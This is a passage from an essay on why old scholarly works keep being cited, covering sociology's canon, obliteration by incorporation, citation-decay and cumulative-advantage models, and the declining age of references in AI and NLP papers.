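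Refuting a classic's claim directly makes the work less useful as a source of hypotheses, since there is little point in testing one that has already failed badly. It may also affect the work's fundamental ideas, if later research still depends on them. The other functions mostly survive, because a book with false conclusions can still be difficult and well made, and everyone who trained in the field will still recognize its title. On Stinchcombe's account, a refuted classic could therefore be cited for much longer than Kaplan's theory suggests, and its citations would be most likely to fall when newer work took over its functions.

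This fits Connell's history of sociology. She reports that sophisticated historical scholarship since the 1960s has steadily undermined the picture of Weber that Talcott Parsons, C. Wright Mills and Reinhard Bendix gave American sociologists, "with little effect so far on sociological theory". The historians were correcting accounts of Weber's work, not refuting it. But if theorists cited Weber mainly to acknowledge his influence on their ideas, learning that they had credited him with the wrong ideas should have mattered to them. It would matter much less if they cited him to place an article in a tradition, because a citation can do that even if the tradition has misread him. Connell was writing in 1997 and gives no figures, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

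### Ideas too familiar to cite

The most successful ideas can lose their citations, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. At first, people who use an idea cite the paper that introduced it. As the idea gains acceptance, it enters textbooks and lectures, and authors start citing a review or a textbook instead. Eventually they cite nothing, because everyone in the field knows the idea. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, wrote an essay in 1975 on "the advantage of being obliterated", since this happens only to work that a field has come to take for granted.

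Cozzens gives the papers that established plate tectonics as an example, citing a 1978 study by Peter Messeri. Geologists stopped citing those papers even though they still accepted that the continents move.

We can write the number of citations that an idea receives as

citations per year = papers that use the idea × share of those papers that cite the source.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 papers a year use a new idea and 80% of them cite the original source, giving it 160 citations. Thirty years later, 2,000 papers a year use the idea but only 4% cite the source, so its citations have halved to 80 while use of the idea has grown tenfold. Meanwhile, a false claim that people still argue about might come up in only 100 papers a year, 95 of which cite its source to attack or defend it. Anyone comparing only the citation counts would conclude that the false claim was slightly more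 successful.

Obliteration is awkward for Kaplan, because an author who uses an idea without naming its originator has failed to acknowledge a debt. Perhaps the debt lapses when the idea becomes common property, but Kaplan's view would then need to explain when that happens. Gilbert's theory explains obliteration more easily. If every competent reader already accepts an idea, citing its source persuades nobody, so authors leave the citation out. By the same reasoning, they should keep citing sources for claims that readers might doubt. If authors do cite this way, steady citation would be a sign that a claim was still in dispute.

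Neither theory makes it obvious why some works escape obliteration. Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein concentration received over 10,000 citations in 1979 alone, and its count had risen in every annual edition of the Science Citation Index up to then. Cozzens asks why everybody kept citing this paper when citations to the plate tectonics papers had declined. Perhaps citing a method saves the author from writing out the procedure, whereas citing a paper on the movement of continents saves no work. This is probably only part of the answer, since Cozzens notes that the highly cited papers in biochemistry are generally about methods, but those in entomology are more often about concepts.

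The idea of obliteration is easy to abuse, since anyone whose paper has been forgotten can claim that it was too successful to cite. To check such a claim, we have to find people using the paper's idea without a reference, for example by searching later papers and textbooks for its characteristic terms. If nobody uses the idea, the field has dropped it. A field can also absorb a mistake as easily as a discovery. Aronson's textbook, for example, treated the effect of choosing a lottery number as more or less common knowledge. If everyone uses an idea without citing it, the field has accepted it, but we still have to check separately whether it is true.

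### Whether a science should forget its founders

If scientists stop citing ideas once they are accepted, a healthy science might rarely mention its founders. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made roughly this point in 1916: "A science which hesitates to forget its founders is lost." Physics students don't read Newton's *Principia*, because a modern textbook explains the same mechanics more briefly and in better notation.

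Merton opened the first chapter of the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure* with Whitehead's sentence. He complained that sociologists confuse the history of theory with its "systematics", the older theory that has survived testing and is still usable. Theory courses tended to summarize past thinkers, with some biography, so a student could finish one knowing what Durkheim thought about suicide but not which of his claims were right.

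But Merton wanted sociologists to keep reading old books. He thought sociology stood somewhere between physics, which has absorbed most of what was useful in its past, and the humanities, where people read the original works for their own sake. Sociologists had not finished extracting what was useful from their field's past. A reader could still come across an idea that nobody had followed up, or find that an earlier writer had reached the same conclusion independently. Readers could also learn from the classics what good intellectual work looks like.

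Jeffrey Alexander made the opposing case in *The Centrality of the Classics* (1987). He argued that natural scientists mostly share their background assumptions, so they can concentrate on disputes about facts. Social scientists study things like beliefs and values, and their own values affect how they describe them. They therefore keep disagreeing about basic matters, such as what counts as a rational action or what holds a society together, and evidence alone does not settle these disagreements. A classic gives them common ground. Two sociologists who cannot agree on a definition of social order can still debate the merits of Durkheim's, because both know it.

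On Alexander's view, a sociologist who cites Durkheim is often taking a position in a continuing argument. Durkheim's long citation record shows that the argument is still going, but not that he was right. Alexander therefore defends reading the classics, but gives us little reason to treat long citation as a sign of truth. Merton is closer to hoping that a field sorts its true claims from its false ones, but on his view people should gradually stop attaching authors' names to the true claims.

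A contributor to the American Sociological Association's newsletter *Perspectives* (2005) answered Alexander that mature sciences are not continually concerned with their founders, and listed excessive concern with the classical theorists first among the dimensions of a crisis in theory. Alexander could reply that this assumes sociology ought to resemble those sciences, which he disputes. The sociologist Seth Abrutyn objects more directly. In *The Pedagogical Dead-End Known as "Classical" Sociological Theory* (2019), he defines a theory as a set of concepts and statements about how they are related, and argues that debating definitions of power or class does not entitle sociologists to redefine science. Others have sided with Alexander, including Paul Adler, who reversed Whitehead's sentence in the title of his opening chapter for a handbook on sociology and the study of organizations, *A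 Social Science which Forgets its Founders is Lost*.

Alexander's explanation is hard to test within sociology. Sociologists may cite the classics because they disagree about basic terms, or they may disagree about basic terms because each generation learns them from a different classic. Comparing disciplines is more informative. Connell observes that, apart from psychoanalysis, no other social science shares sociology's focus on a small group of founders. Political scientists remember Machiavelli and some economists still read Adam Smith, but neither group defines its discipline by studying a few such texts. Political scientists presumably disagree about power and democracy as much as sociologists disagree about class. If they manage without a comparable canon, contested terms alone don't explain why sociology has one.

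### How textbooks choose ancestors

Thomas Kuhn also quoted Whitehead's sentence in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but thought it was not quite right. He wrote that scientists keep their heroes' names but forget or revise what those heroes wrote. He put much of this down to textbooks, which exist to teach students the theories that a field accepts now. Textbook writers mention earlier scientists only for contributions to the problems in the book. When a field replaces its main theory, they have to rewrite the textbooks, and they select a different set of contributions. Students therefore see a series of people who all seem to have worked on today's problems and each added a piece to today's answer.

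In Kuhn's example, Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the mathematical relationship, but he rarely discussed forces when he wrote about falling bodies. The explanation by a constant force was Newton's. By crediting it to Galileo, Newton hid a change in the questions physicists were asking.

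Some textbooks present only the parts of a founder's work that later scientists kept, often in a modernized form. Students who never see the discarded parts will probably conclude that the founder was right about nearly everything, and they may then trust the founder's other claims even if nobody has checked them.

Unlike students in the sciences Kuhn described, sociology students read the original texts, or at least extracts from them. But sociologists also rewrote their past, and Connell's article shows in some detail how.

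### How sociology got its founders

Early sociologists named different founders from Marx, Durkheim and Weber, who are now usually said to have founded the field to make sense of industrial society. In 1896 Franklin Giddings, the first professor of sociology at Columbia University, named Adam Smith as the founding father. In a 1904 talk in London on the founders of sociology, Victor Branford gave the central place to Condorcet. Lester Ward's 1897 list of 37 notable contributors to the new science included Durkheim but neither Marx nor Weber. In 1921 the standard textbook from the University of Chicago mentioned only one work by Weber in about 1,000 pages, and that was in the notes.

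These early sociologists had a theory that societies progress from primitive forms to advanced ones. In 1903 Ward claimed that atrocities were scarcely possible in modern society, and he offered this as proof of progress. In 1916 the British army had 60,000 men killed or wounded on one day of the Battle of the Somme. Sociologists soon wrote much less about progress after the war, and by the 1930s the theory had almost vanished from their books. Connell also points to a broader cultural crisis and to stagnation in European universities as causes. Still, sociologists did roughly what Whitehead recommended. They largely gave up a theory that events had discredited, and Herbert Spencer, one of its most famous advocates, lost his standing along with it.

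Sociology's canon formed later. Parsons built his 1937 book *The Structure of Social Action* around Alfred Marshall, Vilfredo Pareto, Durkheim and Weber, and readers took it as an account of where sociology came from. English translations of Weber's *Protestant Ethic* appeared in 1930, Durkheim's *Division of Labor* in 1933 and his *Rules of Sociological Method* in 1938, and larger selections of Weber and Georg Simmel followed between 1946 and 1950. The number of sociology students in the United States grew enormously after the Second World War, and lecturers needed something to teach them. Books of extracts, published from 1957, let lecturers teach undergraduates a short version of the canon. By 1987 the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate schools, required sociology candidates to know the canonical authors.

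Connell takes her best figures from Jennifer Platt's 1995 study of how American sociologists received Durkheim's *Rules*. The share of introductory textbooks that discussed Durkheim fell after his death, reached its low in the 1930s, and rose to nearly 90% in the 1960s. It rose because American sociologists wanted something different from a founder, since the text had hardly changed apart from the translation and no experiment had confirmed its claims.

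The choice of founders also varied in ways that the truth of their claims can't easily explain. In 1964 Alex Inkeles told students that nearly everyone in sociology would accept Comte, Spencer, Durkheim and Weber as its central figures, but only two of them were on Parsons's list. Pareto gradually dropped out, perhaps because his irony and pessimism made him a poor foundation for a discipline trying to recover, as Connell suggests. Marx joined the canon after student radicals asked for him in the 1960s, and elementary textbooks didn't group him with Durkheim and Weber until the 1970s. Historians of theory hadn't agreed on how to choose founders either. Hinkle (1982), in *Reconstructing the History of Sociological Theory*, found that sociologists had been publishing such histories since 1915 without ever seriously debating the criteria for writing them.

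Connell's own explanation goes beyond this evidence. She argues that the canon gave a divided and marginal discipline a respectable ancestry, and that dropping the theorists of progress also removed empire from the subject. To show how central empire had been, she counted nearly 2,400 reviews in the journal Durkheim edited between 1898 and 1913. Only about 28% dealt with recent or contemporary Europe and North America, while twice as many dealt with ancient, medieval, colonial or remote societies or with surveys of all human history. The count is good evidence that early sociology was not mainly about industrial society, but weaker evidence about why sociologists later chose Weber over Spencer. Connell concedes that the role she gives to a changed audience is hard to document.

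Randall Collins criticized Connell's article in the same issue of the journal, in *A Sociological Guilt Trip*. Nine years later, a working paper, *A Post-Colonial Comment on Collins* (2006), defended Connell's view that sociologists should redraw the history of their discipline. Connell restated her argument in the first chapter of a later book, *Southern Theory*. A Brazilian journal published that chapter in Portuguese as *O Império e a criação de uma Ciência Social* (Connell, 2012). In *A Sociological Breakthrough, not a Sociological Guilt Trip*, Emirbayer (2013) praises the book's insight into how researchers in rich countries produce knowledge, but thinks it overgeneralizes about their theories and doesn't substantiate some of its claims for the alternatives.

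Even if sociologists assembled the canon late, they may have chosen well. Calhoun, in *Whose Classics?*, calls the standard story of a discipline born from political and industrial revolution "true enough", although he agrees that most versions leave out colonization and the encounter with other cultures. Durkheim's obscurity before the late 1930s is poor evidence against him, because few American students could have read the *Rules* before it was translated. His reputation began to rise at about the time the translation appeared, as we would expect if new readers were impressed by the book. But translation alone cannot have been enough, since English-speaking sociologists have forgotten a book by Leopold von Wiese that came out in English in 1932.

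Connell's history weakens the argument that Durkheim's work must be sound because it has survived a century of criticism. For several decades, most American sociologists either ignored the *Rules* or used it as a "punching bag" in arguments about the importance of the individual. Its reputation recovered partly because of translation, a growing student market and the need for a theorist of social solidarity during the Cold War. These would have helped a persuasive book about as much whether its claims were true or false. Connell's history is not direct evidence about whether Durkheim's claims are true, however, and rejecting them because of how he became famous would be the genetic fallacy.

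### What students get from an old text

Teaching probably keeps a text cited by shaping which names researchers know when they start writing. There is a hint of this in a survey of sociologists in Australia and New Zealand in the early 1970s. Among those who said they belonged to a school, three named Marxism, three Weberian sociology and three the ideas of Durkheim, while only four respondents mentioned modern sociologists as an influence. Connell treats this as a sign of how far the American canon had spread. But the numbers are tiny, and we don't know whom the respondents would have named if they had taken different courses.

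Every week lecturers spend on the founders is a week less for later theorists. Abrutyn (2013) describes a time crunch in the teaching of sociological theory that tends to produce a "lost generation" of theorists. If students never study these theorists, they probably won't cite them. Measuring this effect would require comparing reading lists with what the students later cite. Lecture notes would help too, since a reading list doesn't show whether the lecturer presents the claims in an old text as true.

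Abrutyn's advice for courses on classical theory is close to Merton's. He thinks lecturers should teach the classics' theoretical principles, the methods that people built on them and their lasting legacy, and leave out Weber's mental breakdown and the religion that Comte invented. This would save a lot of time, but it has the drawback that Kuhn saw in science textbooks, since a student who is taught only these principles cannot see what the lecturer left out or judge whether the selection was fair.

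Kuhn observed that students in history, philosophy and the social sciences often read classics alongside textbooks, so they meet several competing solutions to the same problem and have to evaluate them themselves. Physics students mostly don't have to do this until late in their training. When the aim is to teach students to evaluate solutions, it hardly matters if some of the solutions are wrong, provided the author argued for them clearly enough for a student to find where the argument fails.

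In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), Mills similarly held up a composite "classic social analyst", drawn from Marx, Durkheim, Weber, Spencer and others, as a model of how to do sociology. These writers contradict each other on too many points to all be right, so Mills must have been recommending their way of working more than their conclusions. A student can learn from Durkheim how to connect a large question to specific evidence even while rejecting his answer.

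Langer's lottery study would also work well in a classroom, perhaps better now than before 2021. A lecturer could describe the football cards, give the two average prices and ask what they show. Most students will probably say that choosing a card made people feel luckier. The lecturer can then ask what else might raise the price, have the students design a version that measures confidence directly, and show them the later experiments. This takes little longer than telling the original story, and students who later cite Langer will know which of her claims they shouldn't rely on.

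## What citation counts show about old works

Citations to Langer's paper were still growing more than forty years after she published it. We can judge how unusual that is by comparing it with ordinary papers. Their typical citation pattern is fairly well known because databases now hold the references of tens of millions of papers, although researchers still argue about what causes it.

### How citations rise and fall

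Citations to most papers rise for a few years, peak and then decline. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (2022) credits Gross and Gross (1927) with the concept of obsolescence, the declining use of research publications over time. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2016), in *Citations*, describe a typical success, a 2008 chemistry paper on an iron-based superconductor. It was cited 353 times in 2008 and 763 times in 2010, its peak year, and less often after that. Almost three-quarters of its 4,647 citations came in the first five years, although the paper was only about eight years old when they counted.

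A minority of papers don't fade on this schedule. Baumgartner and Leydesdorff sorted 2,142 articles that the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published in 1996 into seven groups with similar citation histories. After fifteen years, citations were still rising in two of the groups, which together held fewer than 9% of the articles. Baumgartner and Leydesdorff called the claims in such papers "sticky" and the claims in papers whose citations peak early "transitory".

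Sociologists routinely cite old work. In 2014, more than half of the citations to the two leading American sociology journals went to articles over ten years old, and none of the ten most-cited papers in the *American Journal of Sociology* had declining citations. A forty-year-old paper that people still cite is therefore much less remarkable in sociology than in chemistry.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the decline. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, reports that it may be exponential or follow a slower power law. The difference is large for old papers. If a paper's citations halve every five years, it gets 1/128 as many at age forty as it did at age five. If they fall in inverse proportion to its age, it gets one eighth as many. According to *A mathematical theory of citing*, Sidney Redner found roughly this slower decline in a century of physics papers.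 With the slower decline, a forty-year-old paper that gets a few citations a year may be an ordinary paper that was cited often when it was new.

Raw counts also rise because more papers are published. *Literary runaway* counts 7,085 economics articles in 2003 and 21,280 in 2019, and the number of references per article grew by about 3.3% a year over the same period. Together, these increases mean that economists made about five times as many citations in 2019 as in 2003. An economics classic whose annual citations tripled in those years therefore received a smaller share of the field's citations. Some of the late growth in citations to Langer's paper probably has the same cause.

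### Finding a field's landmarks

To track a paper's citations over time, an analyst must first choose the paper. Reference publication year spectroscopy (RPYS), which Werner Marx, Lutz Bornmann and others introduced in 2014, instead starts with a field's papers and counts all their references by the year the cited work was published. Because recent years tend to have more references than distant ones, the analyst compares each year's count with the median for the five-year period centered on it. Suppose a field's papers contain 10 references to works from 1924, 12 from 1925, 60 from 1926, 11 from 1927 and 13 from 1928. The median is 12, so the count for 1926 is 48 above it, and something published that year is probably a landmark.

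Leydesdorff and colleagues show the result for 3,777 articles from *Scientometrics*, a journal about measuring science. The earliest peak is at 1926, the year Alfred Lotka published his law on how unevenly scientists produce papers. A peak shows only the year, so someone still has to look up which references produced it.

A large peak in a single spectrum could come from a short burst of interest, so it does not show whether a landmark has lasted. Comins and Leydesdorff therefore calculated a separate spectrum for each year of citing papers and stacked them into a heat map, with the cited work's year on the horizontal axis and the citing paper's year on the vertical axis. A work that people cite year after year produces a vertical band, while citations to the newest literature produce a diagonal edge that advances as new work is published. Leydesdorff and colleagues call these short-term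 citations the "currency" of the research front, where researchers respond to each other's latest results.

The map for *Scientometrics* has vertical bands at 1926, 1963, 1973 and 1979, among other years. The research front is much more prominent in the map for *Gene*, a biomedical journal, but the ten works that its authors cite most are all more than ten years old, so a fast-moving field can also have a canon. Price's 1965 paper on networks of scientific papers has faded from the map for *Scientometrics*, and Leydesdorff and colleagues suspect that its ideas became too familiar to need a reference.

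They interpret the lasting bands as concept symbols, Henry Small's term for cited works that each stand for one idea. This is plausible, but a band on the map shows only that authors kept citing works from a certain year, not why.

### Cumulative advantage

One explanation of why a few works get so far ahead has nothing to do with their content. Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists receive more credit than obscure ones for the same contribution, and he named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel about those who have being given more. Price put the idea into mathematical form in 1976 under the name of cumulative advantage. Physicists later called it preferential attachment. In its simplest version, the probability that the next citation goes to paper *i* is

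P(next citation goes to i) = cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where cᵢ is the number of citations paper *i* already has and *n* is the number of papers. If one paper has 90 citations and its only competitor has 10, the next citation goes to the leader nine times out of ten. A paper with no citations could never get its first one under this rule, so modellers usually add a small constant to each paper's count.

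Cumulative advantage can make equally good papers look very unequal. Suppose two papers have one citation each, and each of the next 100 citations goes to one of them with probability proportional to the citations it already has. Whichever paper gets the first of these has a two-thirds chance of getting the next. Every way of dividing the 100 citations between the two papers is equally likely, so the first paper is exactly as likely to get 95 of them as 50. Anyone who saw only a 95-to-5 split would probably conclude that one paper was much better.

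Merton's 1968 article has lasted unusually well. Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010), in *Tracing scientific influence*, counted 741 citations to it up to June 2009. For more than thirty years it received between 5 and about 20 a year, and from 2002 the number rose markedly, though they note that the database was also growing. A new audience may explain the rise better than simple cumulative advantage does, since physicists and mathematicians had by then taken an interest in the effect it describes. Simple cumulative advantage would not keep a paper's citations roughly level for three decades and then raise them.

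How often Merton's work as a whole is cited also depends on the audience. Leydesdorff and colleagues found references to it falling in *Social Studies of Science* but rising in recent years in *Scientometrics*. The truth of his claims can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both journals.

Cumulative advantage alone also cannot explain why most papers are cited less as they get older. *Analysis of Reference and Citation Copying in Evolving Bibliographic Networks* (2019) points out that age always helps a paper under this rule, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. A realistic model therefore needs something that works against age. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) separates aging from cumulative advantage and finds that, for papers with the same number of citations, the rate of new citations declines roughly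 exponentially with age after the first three years.

### The Wang, Song and Barabási model

The best-known attempt to put these effects together is by Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. They assumed that a paper's chance of another citation depends on how many it has, on its age and on its "fitness", which covers the remaining differences between papers. Their formula for the total number of citations a paper has received by time *t* is

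c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ) ÷ σ

The symbols have these meanings:

- c(t) is the number of citations the paper has received by time *t* after publication.
- *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30 throughout.
- λ (lambda) is the paper's relative fitness. It equals ηβ ÷ A, where η is the paper's own fitness, β is the growth rate of the literature and A is a constant that is the same for every paper.
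- μ (mu) is immediacy, which sets how long the paper takes to reach its peak.
- σ (sigma) is longevity, which sets how slowly its citations die away.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases.
- e is the constant 2.718…, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The assumptions are easier to see in the rate at which new citations arrive. Differentiating the formula gives

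new citations per unit of time = λ × P(t) × (c(t) + m)

where P(t) is a curve that rises after publication and then falls, and represents ageing. The last bracket is cumulative advantage. Every paper behaves as if it had started with 30 citations, which is how a new one can get its first.

Over a very long time Φ approaches 1, and the paper's final total is

c(∞) = m × (e^λ − 1)

With λ = 1, this is 30 × (2.718 − 1), or about 51.5 citations. With λ = 2, it is 30 × (7.389 − 1), or about 192, so doubling the fitness almost quadruples the total. Without cumulative advantage, the bracket in the rate equation would stay at 30 and the totals would be 30 and 60. Most of the gap between the two papers therefore comes from earlier citations attracting new ones.

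The formula for a paper's final citation total does not include immediacy or longevity. Two papers with the same fitness (λ) should therefore end up with equal totals, even if one gathers citations much faster at first. Wang and colleagues checked this with papers from three journals of very different prestige. Among papers with λ close to 1, those in *Cell* were ahead in the early years and those in *Physical Review B* were behind, but their totals had largely converged by year twenty.

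They also tested the model's forecasts by estimating the parameters for 1960s physics papers from each paper's first five years of citations, then predicting a range for its total after thirty years. The actual total fell inside the range for 93.5% of the papers. This is impressive, though it depends partly on how wide the ranges were. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, claim that the original authors solved their equations incorrectly. Such an error would cast doubt on what the parameters mean, but it wouldn't change how well the formula fits the data.

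The model's acknowledged exceptions matter more for the study of canonical texts. It cannot account for "second acts", such as the new citations to old superconductivity papers after the discoveries of the 1980s. It also cannot account for Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, which took off four decades after publication, when other scientists began to study networks. These are some of the works that people later call classics, and they revived because of events elsewhere that nobody could have predicted from their early citations.

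Wang and colleagues define fitness as "capturing the community's response to a work" and say that they cannot measure a paper's intrinsic value. High fitness is therefore not proof of merit. A paper's fitness may be high because its claims are true, but also because it supplied a handy method, seemed new at the time or had a famous author. Because the researchers estimate fitness from the citations themselves, using it to explain a paper's long citation is close to circular.

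Langer's paper has very high fitness, even though the claim that made it famous seems to be false. To reach 7,000 citations with *m* at 30, a paper needs a λ of about 5.5, far above the 2 in the example. This estimate is rough because the citation count comes from Google Scholar, which includes more sources than the databases Wang and colleagues used.

Clear writing may also help a paper get cited. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compared the most-cited and least-cited tenths of each year's papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The most-cited papers were easier to read on 12 of 15 measures, and their sentences were about 1.2 words shorter on average. These differences are small and don't prove that clear writing brings citations, but Gelman gave good writing as one reason he had believed Langer.

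### The most-cited papers in large fields

If citations attract citations, we might expect a field's most-cited papers to become harder to displace as the field grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) tested this on about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally citations are distributed. It is 0 if every paper gets the same number and approaches 1 if a single paper gets them all. In the largest fields it was around 0.5, about the same as for income in the most unequal countries. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

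To measure stability, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers in a subject and correlated the ranking with the following year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers on average received as many citations as they had the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. The most-cited papers in large fields therefore seem to escape the usual decline in citations with age.

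Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows. They compare these references to the badges that Stinchcombe described. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they follow the same electrical engineers over time and find some evidence that individuals change how they cite as their field grows. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%.

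The main difficulty, which Chu and Evans acknowledge, is that fields usually grow as they get older. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches before they settle on a productive one, in which case its canon would stabilize over time even if the field's size had no effect. After Chu and Evans controlled for calendar year and subject differences, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. The headline figures imply a rise of almost 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so well over half of the apparent effect of size may come from time or subject differences. They consider the remaining effect robust but do not claim to have ruled out other causes.

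*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) finds that citation inequality at leading AI conferences has not risen steadily over a decade, even though the conferences have grown. But it measures how unevenly citations are spread among papers from the same conference, so it does not directly test whether old papers are crowding out new ones.

A field can keep learning while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. Chu and Evans mention that the most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and had held that position every year since 1982, although the field was far from stagnant. The article describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein, which biologists can use and cite in many different discoveries.

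### How quickly AI researchers stop citing old papers

Machine learning researchers have a reputation for ignoring work more than a few years old. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined this using about 300,000 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. They calculated the average age of each paper's references, then averaged those figures across each field. The table gives some of their results in years.

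| Field | Mean age of references, 2013 | Mean age of references, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Natural language processing | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 10.34 | 13.66 |

The fall in artificial intelligence is less dramatic than it looks, because the average had already dropped to 12.21 by 2014. The first figure probably reflects something unusual about that year's submissions. The average still clearly declined in the other AI fields, whereas references in algorithms and physics grew older.

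Newer work suggests that parts of AI favor recent papers even more strongly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that the references in 2025 papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were 3.6 years old on average, and 62.2% were to papers less than two years old. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the typical age of references in industry-funded AI papers fell steadily between 2018 and 2022.

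In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) used a database of about 240 million papers and reported a fall of 12.8% from its 2015 peak for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and of 5.5% for machine learning. They describe these in one place as falls in the average age of references, and in another as falls in citations to works over ten years old. Either way, the fall for NLP is much smaller than the 44% Nguyen and Eger found, perhaps because the two teams used different collections of papers and started from different years.

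The two teams also disagree about the cause. Nguyen and Eger think the reference lists are young because the field grew rapidly. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so there was far more recent work to cite. In a simple model where a literature has always grown at a continuous rate *g* and authors pick their references at random, the average age of a reference is 1/*g*. The conference figures imply a *g* of about 0.18 a year, which gives an average age of 5.5 years, not far below the actual 6.15. NLP did not always grow at that rate, and its authors don't cite at random, so the agreement is partly luck. But it suggests growth could account for much of the decline.

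Wahle and colleagues reply that the decline remains after they correct for the number of papers, shrinking only from 12.8% to 10.4% in NLP. But their correction is odd, because it divides the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. If a field grew from 1,000 papers to 10,000 while the average age stayed the same, the corrected age would fall by a quarter. A correction for growth should raise it instead, since growth supposedly makes references younger. They have better evidence from mathematics and physics, where years with more papers tended to have older references, so a larger literature doesn't always push out old work. Still, Nguyen and Eger's argument is about how fast a field is growing, which can be slow even when the field is large.

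It matters which side is right, because a field can have young reference lists without having forgotten its old papers. In the random model, every old paper receives the same number of citations each year forever, which is 5.4 with 30 references per paper and *g* at 0.18. Old papers take up a shrinking share of each reference list only because there are so many new papers to cite. According to *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023), researchers have repeatedly confused this effect with obsolescence. Separating the two in AI would require tracking old papers year by year to see whether each one's citations fall.

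There is little evidence on whether a paper's past citations predict its later ones. Wahle and colleagues ranked old NLP papers by their citations in two successive periods. For papers from the 1980s, the rankings in the next two decades were almost unrelated (correlation −0.04). Rankings of older papers in the early and late 2010s had correlations between 0.28 and 0.46, so the order had become somewhat more stable, mainly at the top. *Crystal* (2026) rates how much each citation matters to the citing paper, and finds that a 1996 paper by Adam Berger and colleagues kept attracting important citations for more than two decades. The 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of neural network, became prominent only once computers were powerful enough to make the network practical.

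In a field like this, it is rare for a paper to still be cited after thirty years. Its survival shows that it offered later authors something most papers did not, but it doesn't show what. The 1976 protein method and Langer's paper appeared within a year of each other, and both have been cited for decades, but only the method gives its users a regular chance to notice if it doesn't work. We know this from what the two papers contain and how people use them. From the citation counts alone, we could not tell whether a field keeps citing a paper because it is true or out of habit.

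## What authors say about the old works they cite

A citation count gives every reference the same weight. Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild (2019), in *Citation concept analysis (CCA)*, imagine two papers from the same field and year. Twelve later papers each mention the first one once, in a long list of references, while eight later papers discuss the second at length. The first has more citations, but the second was probably more useful. To tell such cases apart, we have to read what authors write when they cite a work.

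### Reading the sentence around a citation

The citation context is the passage around a reference, though researchers often use only the sentence that contains the reference. They collect papers that cite a work, find each place where the reference appears, and code the sentences.

Some studies classify citations by the citing author's purpose. Bornmann and colleagues report a 2016 study that did this for papers on natural language processing. About 18% of the citations were to work that the author used, 15% criticized the cited work and 9% compared it with something else, but 47% were classed as "other". In tone, 30% were positive, 12% negative and 58% neutral. Most citations therefore didn't show whether the author approved of the cited work, let alone thought its claims were true.

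The other kind of coding records what the author takes from the work, which is usually easier to see. Suppose an author writes that people feel luckier with lottery numbers they picked themselves, and cites Langer. We can tell that the citation is for her claim about choosing, not her definition or method, even though we can't tell whether the author felt indebted to her or wanted to impress a referee.

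### Works that stand for one idea

Henry Small used this second kind of coding in a 1978 study of highly cited chemistry papers. *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, by Garfield, Malin and Small, describes the procedure. For each highly cited paper, the researchers sampled the papers citing it, found the reference in each text and noted the citing author's words. In general, the more citations a paper had, the more uniform the wording was. Chemists invariably associated certain papers with terms such as "Hammond's postulate" or "orbital symmetry rules".

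Small called such papers concept symbols, because each had come to stand for one idea, method or set of data. His account fits both Kaplan's theory and Gilbert's, since an author can cite a concept symbol to credit earlier work or to persuade a reader.

Small and Greenlee (1980), in *Citation context analysis of a co-citation cluster*, applied the method to 47 papers on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Each paper had at least 16 citations in 1976. They gave each one a short label and a uniformity score, the share of the citing passages that fitted the label. The scores average about 76%. Nine papers scored 100% and only two below 50%. The oldest of the 47 dated from 1969, so a work doesn't need decades to become a concept symbol.

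Most of the labels name things or procedures, such as "plasmid RP4" (a small ring of DNA) or "drosophila DNA cloning". An author who cites a paper as the source of a plasmid isn't making a claim that a later experiment could refute. A few labels are closer to factual claims. "Histone gene reiteration", for example, means that the genes for certain proteins occur in many copies. Uniform citation therefore shows that authors agree on what to cite a paper for, which may have little to do with whether its conclusions are true.

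Garfield and colleagues warn that "an idea need not be correct to be important". Their example is polywater, a supposed new form of water. Critics cited some of the papers on it many times, because the substance would have been fundamentally important if anyone had shown that it existed.

### What authors take from Kuhn and Popper

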